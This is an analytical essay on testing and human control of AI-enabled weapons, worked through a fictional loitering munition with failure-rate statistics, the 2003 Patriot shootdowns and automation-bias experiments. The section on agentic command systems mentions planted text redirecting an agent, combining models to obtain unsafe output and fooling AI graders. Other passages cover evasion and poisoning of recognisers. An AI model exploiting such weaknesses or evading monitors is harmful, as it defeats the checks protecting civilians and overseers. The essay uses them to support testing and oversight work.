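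Critics doubt that the Pentagon will apply its safeguards seriously. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cites the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The group calls this a clear sign that the department is "unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards". The dispute is some evidence of the department's priorities, but it concerned a supplier's contract and does not show how officials conduct senior reviews. A January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, is more direct evidence. It says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

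The exemptions seem less of a weakness than the waivers. Most exempt weapons either attack what an operator has chosen or defend against incoming attacks under supervision, and all of them need testing. The main danger with exemptions is that a weapon is wrongly classified as exempt, for instance a munition with an autonomous mode that the Army says it will not use. Waivers can apply to any weapon, including the area version, and they remove the only reviewers outside the service that wants the weapon. Officials are most likely to grant waivers during a war, when the enemy is also most likely to use decoys that no tester has seen.

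The annual reports to Congress should help show how often officials waive the review. For example, a report listing eight approvals, two rejections and one short waiver would support the Pentagon's account, while one listing eleven waivers would support the critics. The public does not have these figures, and a committee member who did would still need the test results to know whether any approvals were sound.

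## How a learned weapon is tested, and what the results support

Test results for the fictional munition would come from six stages, ranging from tests on stored images to reports from soldiers in the field. The early stages are cheap enough for testers to run thousands of trials. Later stages are more realistic but usually yield only tens or hundreds. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testers can demonstrate, and the results apply only to the kinds of conditions the trials covered.

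### From stored images to soldiers' reports

Testing begins with images that the recogniser has never seen. Testers compare the boxes it draws with the correct labels and count missed targets and false alarms by distance, light and type of vehicle. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes four collections of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with testers. The fourth, the independent test set, stays with the testers and may not contain any item from the other three. Keeping this set from the developers helps because engineers who repeatedly see their score on the same images tend to keep whichever changes suit those images. A careful tester would hold back every image from certain locations, since two film frames taken a second apart are different images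 but show almost the same thing.

Tests on separate images don't account for the munition's movement. The camera's view of a vehicle depends on the flight path, and the munition attacks only after twenty high scores in a row. Engineers therefore simulate the munition's flight through a virtual landscape. They can repeat a flight thousands of times with fog, a broken radio link or a bus emerging from behind a barn, and count wrong attacks, aborts and late landings. The results don't cover anything the programmers did not model, such as mud on a tank or glare from a bus window.

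In the next stage, known as hardware in the loop, the munition's real computer sits on a bench while a simulator feeds it scenes. Testers measure its speed, look for crashes and overheating, and check that the recogniser gives the same outputs as it did in the laboratory. The outputs may differ because engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, an effect that the manual tells testers to consider. Speed matters because the vehicle may move behind a house while the munition is collecting its twenty frames, which takes two-thirds of a second at 30 frames a second but two seconds at 10. A bench test cannot fully reproduce wind, vibration or natural light.

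In live range trials, the complete munition flies over real vehicles. The 140 simulated attacks took place at this stage. The munition selects a target and starts its dive, then the software records an attack and pulls the munition up. Testers measure which target it chose and how close to that target it would have struck. But a range has less traffic and clutter than most battlefields, and safety rules restrict what testers can do there.

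Tests of the Small Diameter Bomb II, a 250-pound American glide bomb, illustrate the scale of weapons testing. Its seeker distinguishes wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, though perhaps by written rules instead of learned ones. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported for fiscal year 2018 that aircraft had carried the seeker past targets more than 2,260 times without releasing a bomb. The Air Force had used only 101 bombs in all tests up to then. One series of 31 drops included decoys, GPS interference and vehicles that stopped and started, and six drops failed. DOT&E later noted that range safety restrictions still prevented realistic use of complete bombs.

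In operational trials, ordinary troops use the weapon, often with other soldiers playing the enemy. Testers measure whether a unit can complete its mission, so the results include failures unrelated to recognition. In the bomb's operational trials, seven of the first 31 releases failed. The causes DOT&E identified included a planning error, wrong keys for the data link and an electrical fault, but no misidentified vehicle. Separate experiments test whether soldiers can supervise a weapon properly. Operational trials are expensive and few, so they rarely reveal uncommon failures. Fewer people may soon oversee them, because the defence secretary ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to cut functions and civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

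Once the munition is in service, the Army monitors it by gathering video, crews' reports and records of aborted attacks, and by looking for signs that the surroundings have changed. The manual calls for timely detection of "data drift", a change in what the system's sensors detect, and for ways to return to an earlier version of the software. Some failures will go unrecorded, such as when the munition flies over a tank without attacking it.

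Software can also flag images that look unlike the training data, but these flags may not predict errors well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a test of four trained copies of a radar recogniser on the same 1,345 simulated images. At one setting, the share of images flagged as unfamiliar ranged from 45% to 93% across the copies, even though the models in the study classified these images very well on average. Retraining the munition's recogniser could therefore change how often images are flagged without changing how often the recogniser is wrong.

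### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition makes n attacks in a test and all of them are correct. Its true failure rate, p, need not be zero. The chance of n correct attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

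| Correct attacks, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Failures raise the number needed further. If one attack goes wrong, testers need 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to show a rate below 1 in 100.

The glide bomb's test results show how little a small sample can prove. Early in operational testing, the bomb flew reliably in 17 of 20 attempts, or 85%, and it needed to reach 80% by the end of those tests. DOT&E called the estimate acceptable but "insufficient to state with confidence" that the bomb would meet its final requirements. With three failures in 20 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 34%, so the true reliability could have been as low as about 66%.

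The same kind of calculation shows how firmly the munition's 140 trials support the lawyer's opinion. In open country, one of the 100 attacks would have hit a civilian vehicle (the tractor), and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 4.7%. Near villages, nine of the 40 attacks would have hit one, and the 95% lower bound is about 12%. The lawyer therefore has good statistical grounds for forbidding use near villages. The trials support the approval for open country less firmly, because the true rate could be nearly five times the observed one.

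These bounds hold only if the trials are independent, are run under the same conditions as real use, and all test the same version of the weapon.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of error. The frames in the twenty-frame rule show the same bus from nearly the same angle within a second or two, so if the recogniser gets the first frame wrong, it will probably get the others wrong as well. The rule therefore gives less protection than it would if each frame had an independent 10% chance of error, in which case twenty errors in a row would almost never happen.

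Range trials have the same weakness. Suppose testers make 300 flights over only ten vehicles, thirty for each. If results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the 300 flights by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 15% instead of 1%.

The condition about real use is harder to meet, because nobody can draw a random sample of future battlefields. Testers have to choose the scenes, and 299 flights over a desert without a failure would be little evidence of how the weapon performs over farmland.

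### How the mix of vehicles changes the result

A recogniser that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about half the vehicles it flags if few vehicles in the area are military. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of military vehicles it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of civilian vehicles it ignores.

Suppose a recogniser has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and is used in an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 99. About 49% of the 194 flagged vehicles are therefore military. If half of the 10,000 were military, it would flag 4,750 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so about 99% of the flagged vehicles would be military.

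In general, if m is the share of all vehicles that are military, the share of flagged vehicles that are military is:

0.95m / (0.95m + 0.01(1 − m))

With these two figures, about 97% of flagged vehicles would be military where one vehicle in four is military, and about 78% where one in 28 is. This effect alone could explain why the munition hit armoured vehicles in 97% of its attacks in open country but 78% near villages. The recogniser may be no worse at recognising vehicles near villages, but it encounters more buses there.

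A weapon's success rate on a test range depends partly on how many buses the Army parks beside the tanks. A reviewer therefore needs the weapon's sensitivity and specificity in each kind of place, and an estimate of the traffic where soldiers will use it.

### New surroundings and deliberate deception

Sensitivity and specificity can themselves change when the munition moves to a new place. The thermal recogniser built by Safdar and colleagues lost most of its accuracy when the distance grew from 2.5 to 3 km. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, compared several kinds of distribution shift using synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path. The researchers, at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected about 194,000 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. They then trained ten recognisers to name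 the type. The one that did best when training and test images came from the same mix had these results:

| Difference between training and test images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None: both came from the same mix | 96.4% |
| Another radar frequency | 89.2% |
| Another orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Radar looked down more steeply | 39.9% |
| Radar saw the vehicles from other sides | 26.4% |
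| Trained on sand and bare soil, tested in a city, a factory and woodland | 19.5% |

In woodland the figure was 2.7%. Another recogniser scored lower on the ordinary test, at 89.1%, but higher in the new settings, at 33.6%, so a buyer who compared only the ordinary scores would have chosen the worse one for unfamiliar places. The munition may do better than these recognisers, because telling armoured vehicles from civilian ones is easier than naming 40 types. The results still suggest testing changes of setting and viewing angle first, because these lowered scores far more than changes to the radar signal did.

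Good scores on an old test can also mislead. Liu and colleagues note that recognisers reach nearly 99% on MSTAR, a set of American radar images from the 1990s that mostly show military vehicles centred on flat grass. Their own collection also has gaps, because they gathered most of it at night, in light wind and without rain or snow.

An enemy can also cause recognition errors deliberately. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and image tampering among the things a radar recogniser should withstand, along with ordinary changes such as a different pose or a partly hidden vehicle. If the recogniser fails on 1% of scenes, a vehicle that drives past by chance has a 1% chance of being misidentified. But an enemy who discovers what those scenes have in common can reproduce it on every vehicle. The 3/n bound therefore doesn't apply to deception, however many random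 trials support it.

Testers also have a team of specialists try to fool the weapon. The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testing to include evasion, which means deceiving a finished model, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data used to train or test it. Useful results would include how long the team needed, what it knew about the recogniser and whether its attacks still worked outdoors. If the team finds no way to fool the weapon, that shows only that this team couldn't do it with the time and tools it had.

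### Checking the simulator and retesting after updates

The Army could hardly fly 2,995 live trials, so any claim about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would probably rest on simulation. The claim would describe performance against simulated vehicles in a simulated landscape, and it would apply to the real munition only if the simulated results matched real ones.

Engineers check the simulator by reproducing real flights in it and comparing the outcomes. If it predicted two attacks on civilian vehicles near villages where the range trials produced nine, it would greatly underestimate the risk of such attacks. Engineers might then adjust it until it produced nine, but having used those flights to adjust the simulator, they would need new ones to test it. Even a good match would validate the simulator only for conditions like those on the range, so one checked in summer would remain unproven for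 snow.

For the glide bomb, the manufacturer refined its simulator with data from the 2,260 seeker runs and from weapon flights. DOT&E found the model adequate for the bomb's movement in the flights made so far, and advised using as many drops as possible to check it further. A learned recogniser's reaction to an artificial picture of a bus is much harder to validate than the bomb's movement, which follows well-known physics. That reaction is also the part of the simulation that matters most for civilians.

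Updates create a similar problem. After a change, engineers rerun the old tests to see whether anything has become worse, a practice called regression testing. Suppose the Army retrains the munition's recogniser with the 3,000 pictures of combine harvesters and tests it on 10,000 older images. The old version got 200 of them wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong. The new version has corrected 90 errors but introduced 40, and in all 40 it mistakes a snow-covered lorry for an armoured vehicle. Engineers will find this only if they compare the two versions' results image by image.

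The manual points out that training a model twice on the same data can produce different models. A retrained model therefore needs a regression test even if its training data has not changed.

Regression tests can also be too narrow. The Air Force fixed a fault in the glide bomb after a failure in October 2014, but a failure in operational testing in 2018 appeared to have the same cause. Test results may also depend on the aircraft that carries the weapon. The first phase of the bomb's operational tests used 59 weapons on the F-15E and ended in December 2019, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*. DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal year 2024 that the programme had verified the bomb's effectiveness on that aircraft but not yet on the F/A-18E/F or two versions of the F-35. A new camera or processor could similarly cast doubt on the munition's earlier test results.

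Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts with each new version. An army that updates its recogniser every month cannot fly 299 new trials each time. It can test the new version on all the stored images, fly a few live trials in the conditions the update was meant to fix, and argue that the rest of the earlier evidence still applies. This is often reasonable, but the estimated failure rate then depends partly on that argument.

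### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case sets out such arguments so that others can examine them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe its three parts. The claim is what must be true for the weapon to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument is the reason evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the weapon in service. They worry most about cases with plenty of evidence and a poor argument, because these look convincing.

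The main claim about the munition might be that, in open country in summer daylight, fewer than 5 in 100 attacks will hit a civilian vehicle. This claim depends on five smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser seldom takes civilian vehicles for armoured ones | Independent test images; attempts to deceive it | The images include the kinds of vehicle that soldiers will meet |
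| The complete munition does as well as the recogniser alone | Bench tests; 100 range attacks in open country | The attacks were independent and used the final version |
| It stays within its area and time limit | Inspection of the code; simulation; flights | The simulator reproduces wind and radio failures correctly |
| Soldiers launch it only in approved conditions | Training records; operational trials | Soldiers can recognise those conditions in time |
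| The places where soldiers use it resemble the test range | Maps, traffic counts and intelligence reports | The surroundings and the enemy's behaviour will not change much (weakest inference) |

The last inference is the weakest because it covers places not yet chosen and an enemy with a reason to make the weapon fail. More trials on the same range would tighten the statistical bound but would not strengthen this inference. Trials at a second and third site would help somewhat, especially if testers picked sites unlike the first.

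The Army could also narrow the claim. It could limit the claim to one region, require a recent traffic count before each launch, and have the approval lapse after six months unless someone renews it. If crews reported a new kind of lorry or decoy, the approval could be suspended until testers had tried the munition against it. These limits would make the weapon less useful but the claim much easier to defend.

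### When the system plans in many steps

The munition's recogniser does one task. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational data and offer options to commanders. An agent of this kind receives an objective and works out its own steps. It may choose which sources to consult, use other software, delegate tasks to other agents and keep a memory of earlier work. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

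Richard and colleagues examined what such a promise would require. From 26 public documents, mostly American, British and from NATO, they collected 240 testing practices, and they also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that agents weaken all of them. Suppose that a headquarters agent reads drone video and reports, then proposes where soldiers should send the munition. Most of the assumptions are easy to see in this example:

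- Similar cases behave alike. Testers normally sample one case from each group of similar ones. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to move two units. One move sends a maintenance unit to another support area, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it starts. A tester who groups both as "reassign a unit" might sample only the harmless one.
- Testers know the inputs. The headquarters agent chooses which reports to read, and some may contain text that an enemy planted to redirect it.
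- Repeated trials are independent. Each of the agent's steps depends on the one before, so an early mistake about a road can spoil everything that follows. Even if every step were separately 99% reliable, a plan of 50 steps would be entirely correct only about 61% of the time.
- Old evidence stays valid until someone changes the software. An agent with a memory can behave differently next month although its version number is the same.
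- Safe parts make a safe whole. The paper cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

The other assumptions are that the agent's connections to other systems stay fixed, that its objective does not drift, and that a person can supervise it.

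This undermines the simple failure bound. If the headquarters agent remembers each of 299 clean trials, the last trial tests a somewhat different system from the first. Testers could erase its memory before every trial, but then they would be testing a different agent from the one soldiers will use. The Army could also erase the memory in service, which would make the old results more relevant but the agent much less useful.

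Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. They propose limiting an agent to a defined role, judging the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, and measuring how much results vary between identical runs. Separate software could check important actions against fixed rules before they take effect, for example by rejecting any attack area that contains a village on the map. The Army could keep an unchanged copy of the certified agent, give it some of the same tasks as the agent in service, and check whether their behavior diverges. Language models could help grade the thousands of recorded steps, but Richard and colleagues warn that such graders can be fooled and consider them suitable for sorting cases, not for certification.

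The paper analyses documents and includes no trials of military agents. It acknowledges that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems. Its argument is most convincing about memory, because a system that changes from trial to trial plainly breaks the condition the statistics depend on. Other problems, such as decoys and new surroundings, already affect the munition and differ mainly in degree for agents.

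The US Department of Defense's December 2024 manual concentrates on models trained from labelled examples, like the munition's recogniser. It explicitly excludes generative AI, which agents of this kind usually run on, until testing procedures mature.

### What a legal reviewer can learn from the tests

Test results are most useful to a lawyer for setting conditions on use, such as keeping the munition away from villages. They can also bound the failure rate within those conditions, if the trials were independent and used the version that soldiers will receive.

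The lawyer will not learn of most rare failures from the test results. An error that occurs once in 5,000 attacks would probably not appear in 140 trials, but an army that fired 20,000 munitions should expect about four such errors. The results also give little basis for predicting how the weapon will respond to a new decoy, or how often it will fail in a region where nobody has flown it.

Testers can report that up to about five attacks in 100 may hit civilian vehicles in open country, but they cannot say whether that rate is acceptable or whether a particular attack would be proportionate.

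The lawyer can learn much more by asking a few questions about each figure:

- How many different vehicles and places did the trials include?
- Which version of the recogniser did the testers use, and what has changed since?
- What share of the vehicles was civilian, and who decided that?
- What did the munition hit in each wrong attack?
- Which results came from simulation, and how did engineers check the simulator?

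If the testers cannot answer, the lawyer can ask for more trials or restrict the approval to the conditions that the existing ones covered.

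## Testing whether people keep control

The tests in the previous section mostly measure the weapon. Testing whether a soldier could prevent one of its mistakes requires trials that also study the soldier. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that people oversee a system just because an operator is present. They did not assess human oversight themselves, partly because doing so requires experiments on people.

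### Five parts of control

A soldier in control of the munition understands what it will do, has the information to judge an attack and the time to decide, has a working way to stop the attack, and stops it when the munition is wrong. Testers can measure each of these. The table covers the area version, which attacks by itself, and the tap version, which waits for the soldier's tap.

| Part of control | Measure | Area version | Tap version |
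|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of test scenes in which soldiers correctly predict what the munition will do | Do they know that it goes on attacking after the link fails? | Do they know that it boxes combine harvesters at dusk? |
| Information | Share of nearby people and vehicles that soldiers can name when testers pause the trial | Nothing new arrives after the link fails | Depends on how much of the scene the screen shows |
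| Time | Seconds in which stopping still works, compared with the time that 95% of soldiers need | A few seconds | As long as the vehicle stays in view |
| Ability to stop | Share of abort commands that work, with and without jamming | None work after the link fails | Without a tap, it never attacks |
| Action | Share of wrong attacks that soldiers prevent, and share of right ones that they allow | Counted in aborts | Counted in boxes left untapped |

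An average response time can hide how often soldiers respond too late. Suppose the area version takes two seconds to collect its twenty frames and six to dive, and the soldier can abort until one second before impact. That gives the soldier seven seconds. If one soldier in ten needs longer, about one wrong attack in ten will go ahead for that reason alone, even if the average response takes only four seconds.

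Small losses at each step also add up. If soldiers have the right information in 90% of wrong attacks, enough time in 90% of those, a working abort in 90% of those, and use it in 90% of those, they prevent only about 66% of wrong attacks.

The last row needs two figures, because a soldier who refuses every box prevents all the wrong attacks but also all the correct ones. Without the tap, the munition made 40 attacks near villages, nine of them (22.5%) on civilian vehicles. Suppose the tap version draws the same 40 boxes, and soldiers tap all 31 correct ones and refuse six of the nine wrong ones. Then three of 34 attacks, or 9%, would hit civilian vehicles. If soldiers refused only one wrong box, the figure would be 21%, almost the same as without the tap.

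Counting refusals can miss problems with the information people are shown. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. For example, if the tap version zoomed in on each tank, a soldier might never see a clinic beside it. Testers should therefore compare what was on the screen with a full recording of the area.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

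During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot classified targets by programmed criteria, so the accidents are evidence about crews and procedures, not about machine learning. The Army psychologist John Hawley describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

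The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that the jet's descent matched them.

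The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without alerting its pilot and navigator. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

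The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. The inquiry named the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the missing codes among the contributory factors. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible because the procedures gave the crew little chance of noticing the error. A test of reaction time alone would have missed this problem, because the crew had time to act but misidentified the jet.

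After this accident, Hawley writes, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would look again before a launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order triggered an immediate launch that destroyed the F/A-18.

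Central Command's summary instead describes staff who had to launch quickly because two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and it does not explain the misidentification, as NBC News reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The findings took more than 20 months to come out, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

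If Hawley's account is right, a simple question in training might have exposed the danger: what happens if you bring the launchers to ready in automatic mode? Testers could ask similar questions of the munition's crews, such as what the munition does if the link fails halfway through a dive.

The general who requested a later Army study worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that US and allied forces soon controlled the air. The crews were then relying on automation suited to heavy missile attacks while surrounded by friendly aircraft. The munition's surroundings change in a similar way near villages. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

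### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

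With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI.

These figures measure reliance, which is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice may often have been sensible. The result for the most knowledgeable people is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The participants were members of the public doing a single task, and Horowitz and Kahn recommend studying security personnel and other tasks.

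In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% range 4.4% to 12.1%) and the comparison group 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences such as skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the gap but say they cannot prove it.

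Participants rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Counting trials with right and wrong advice together, participants in each group rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, while cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and members of the public in 9.0%. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people, as when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

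Serving personnel in Israel showed a similar reluctance. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Comparing approval rates also doesn't show whether people judge strikes well. For example, soldiers who approved 95% of strikes on human advice and 85% on AI advice would show an aversion to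 AI while still approving nearly every strike.

AI labels made no significant difference to the decisions of Australian officer cadets who watched video clips and chose whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 cadets with clear footage and 27 others with blurred footage in 2024. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong labels and some had none. In the clear footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in uniform held a rifle, but 32% when the person held an unusually shaped camera. Cadets mostly felt confident even when they were wrong. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the results suggest that a correct label may not help a soldier who already feels sure.

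Other experiments found much more overreliance. In two simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random AI feedback reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists got only 45.5% of cases right, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were correct.

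The order of steps may explain part of the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance. The tap version draws its box before the soldier decides, so the cadets' 8.3% may be too optimistic for it. The manufacturer could make soldiers mark a vehicle before the box appears, though this would add a few seconds. Training may not remove the need for such changes, because CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

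### Why a control test can mislead

Soldiers in a trial know someone is looking for their mistakes, so they may examine each box more carefully than they would in service. But participants in a laboratory may also agree with a machine more readily, because errors there harm nobody.

It is especially hard to test how soldiers handle rare errors. In open country only three of the munition's 100 attacks were wrong, so testers would need more than 3,000 boxes to see how soldiers handle 100 wrong ones. They could plant extra errors, but soldiers who often see errors become more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people follow bad advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The best compromise is probably to hide a few wrong boxes in weeks of ordinary training without telling crews when they will appear.

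What soldiers hear about a weapon's testing can also affect how much they rely on it. The West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the cadets could not judge its accuracy from the description. If the Army tells crews that the munition passed rigorous trials but withholds its error rates, they may check it less without knowing whether that is justified.

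Combat also differs in pace from most trials. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A two-hour trial with a target every ten minutes reproduces neither the boredom nor the panic. Fatigue may also change how crews judge targets. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. The munition's trials should therefore include crews at the end of a night shift.

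Results for one soldier with one munition may not hold if the Army later gives each soldier several. Just Security notes that Anduril already describes teams of drones under a single operator. Suppose each munition draws a new box about every two minutes, at random, and judging a box takes six seconds. With k munitions, the chance that another box appears while the soldier is busy is:

1 − e^(−(k − 1) × 6/120)

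That is about 5% with two munitions, 30% with eight and 61% with twenty. Real boxes would probably cluster, because a convoy might come into view of several munitions at once. Testers should therefore report how many weapons each soldier supervised, and the Army should repeat the test before raising that number.

### One attack or the whole operation

Most of these measures assume that a person judges each attack, but US policy does not require this. It lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" before launch.

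The argument for judging control attack by attack is that people can't weigh every danger before launch, such as the danger to a bus that has yet to arrive. But approving each attack may mean little if the soldier has two seconds to do it. An operator's control over a single attack must also end at some point. According to Just Security, operators mostly piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, but gave up control at the final dive.

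Testers can also measure planning decisions. They could give officers maps and intelligence reports, ask them to draw search squares and set time limits, and then replay recorded traffic. Suppose civilian vehicles the officers did not expect enter 3 of 60 squares within five minutes and 21 within thirty. The officers would have much less control over a thirty-minute search than a five-minute one, and the Army could shorten the time limit.

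Just Security describes a case in which a plan goes out of date. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks. Doing so would arguably break the link to the commander's decision to attack the formation.

Limits on area and time could be enough for the munition wherever trials show that officers can predict what will enter the square. These limits are probably not enough near villages, so the Army would have to use the tap version there.

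Controlling each attack well does not settle how many attacks there should be. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. To illustrate, he compares a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Soldiers could judge each of those 50 correctly without anyone having decided that the total destruction was acceptable. A commander could set a daily limit on attacks, and testers could check in exercises whether the unit keeps to it and who approves exceptions.

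## Why test results are secret, and who may see them

Much of the argument about secrecy is about whether a government can inform legislators without helping an enemy, and the answer depends on the kind of evidence. The fictional munition's test report, for example, contains both the rate at which the munition attacks buses, which a legislator could use, and information that would help an enemy decide where to park its tanks.

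### What each kind of evidence would reveal

| Evidence | What an enemy could gain | What an outsider could learn | Would a summary serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which vehicles, seasons and viewing angles are missing | Whether the pictures include buses, and whether the labels are right | Partly; counts of pictures can't show labelling mistakes |
| Error rates by condition | Where and when to hide tanks | How often attacks would hit civilian vehicles | Only if it reports different conditions separately |
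| Known failures | A mistake to provoke on purpose | Whether the Army finds and repairs faults | Yes, especially after a repair |
| Model weights | A copy on which to try out disguises | Very little without test images | No |
| Legal opinion | Places where the munition may not attack | The reasoning, and whether the approval has conditions | Mostly |
| Test method | Conditions and decoys that nobody tried | Whether the tests could support the claim at all | Yes |

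Model weights, the recogniser's internal numbers, would probably do the most harm if an enemy obtained them. Its engineers could then run the recogniser on their own computers and try thousands of disguises in a day, whereas otherwise they can study the munition only by watching it attack. The public loses little when the weights are kept secret, because outsiders mainly want to know how the recogniser behaves, and they can learn that better from test results than from a file of several million numbers.

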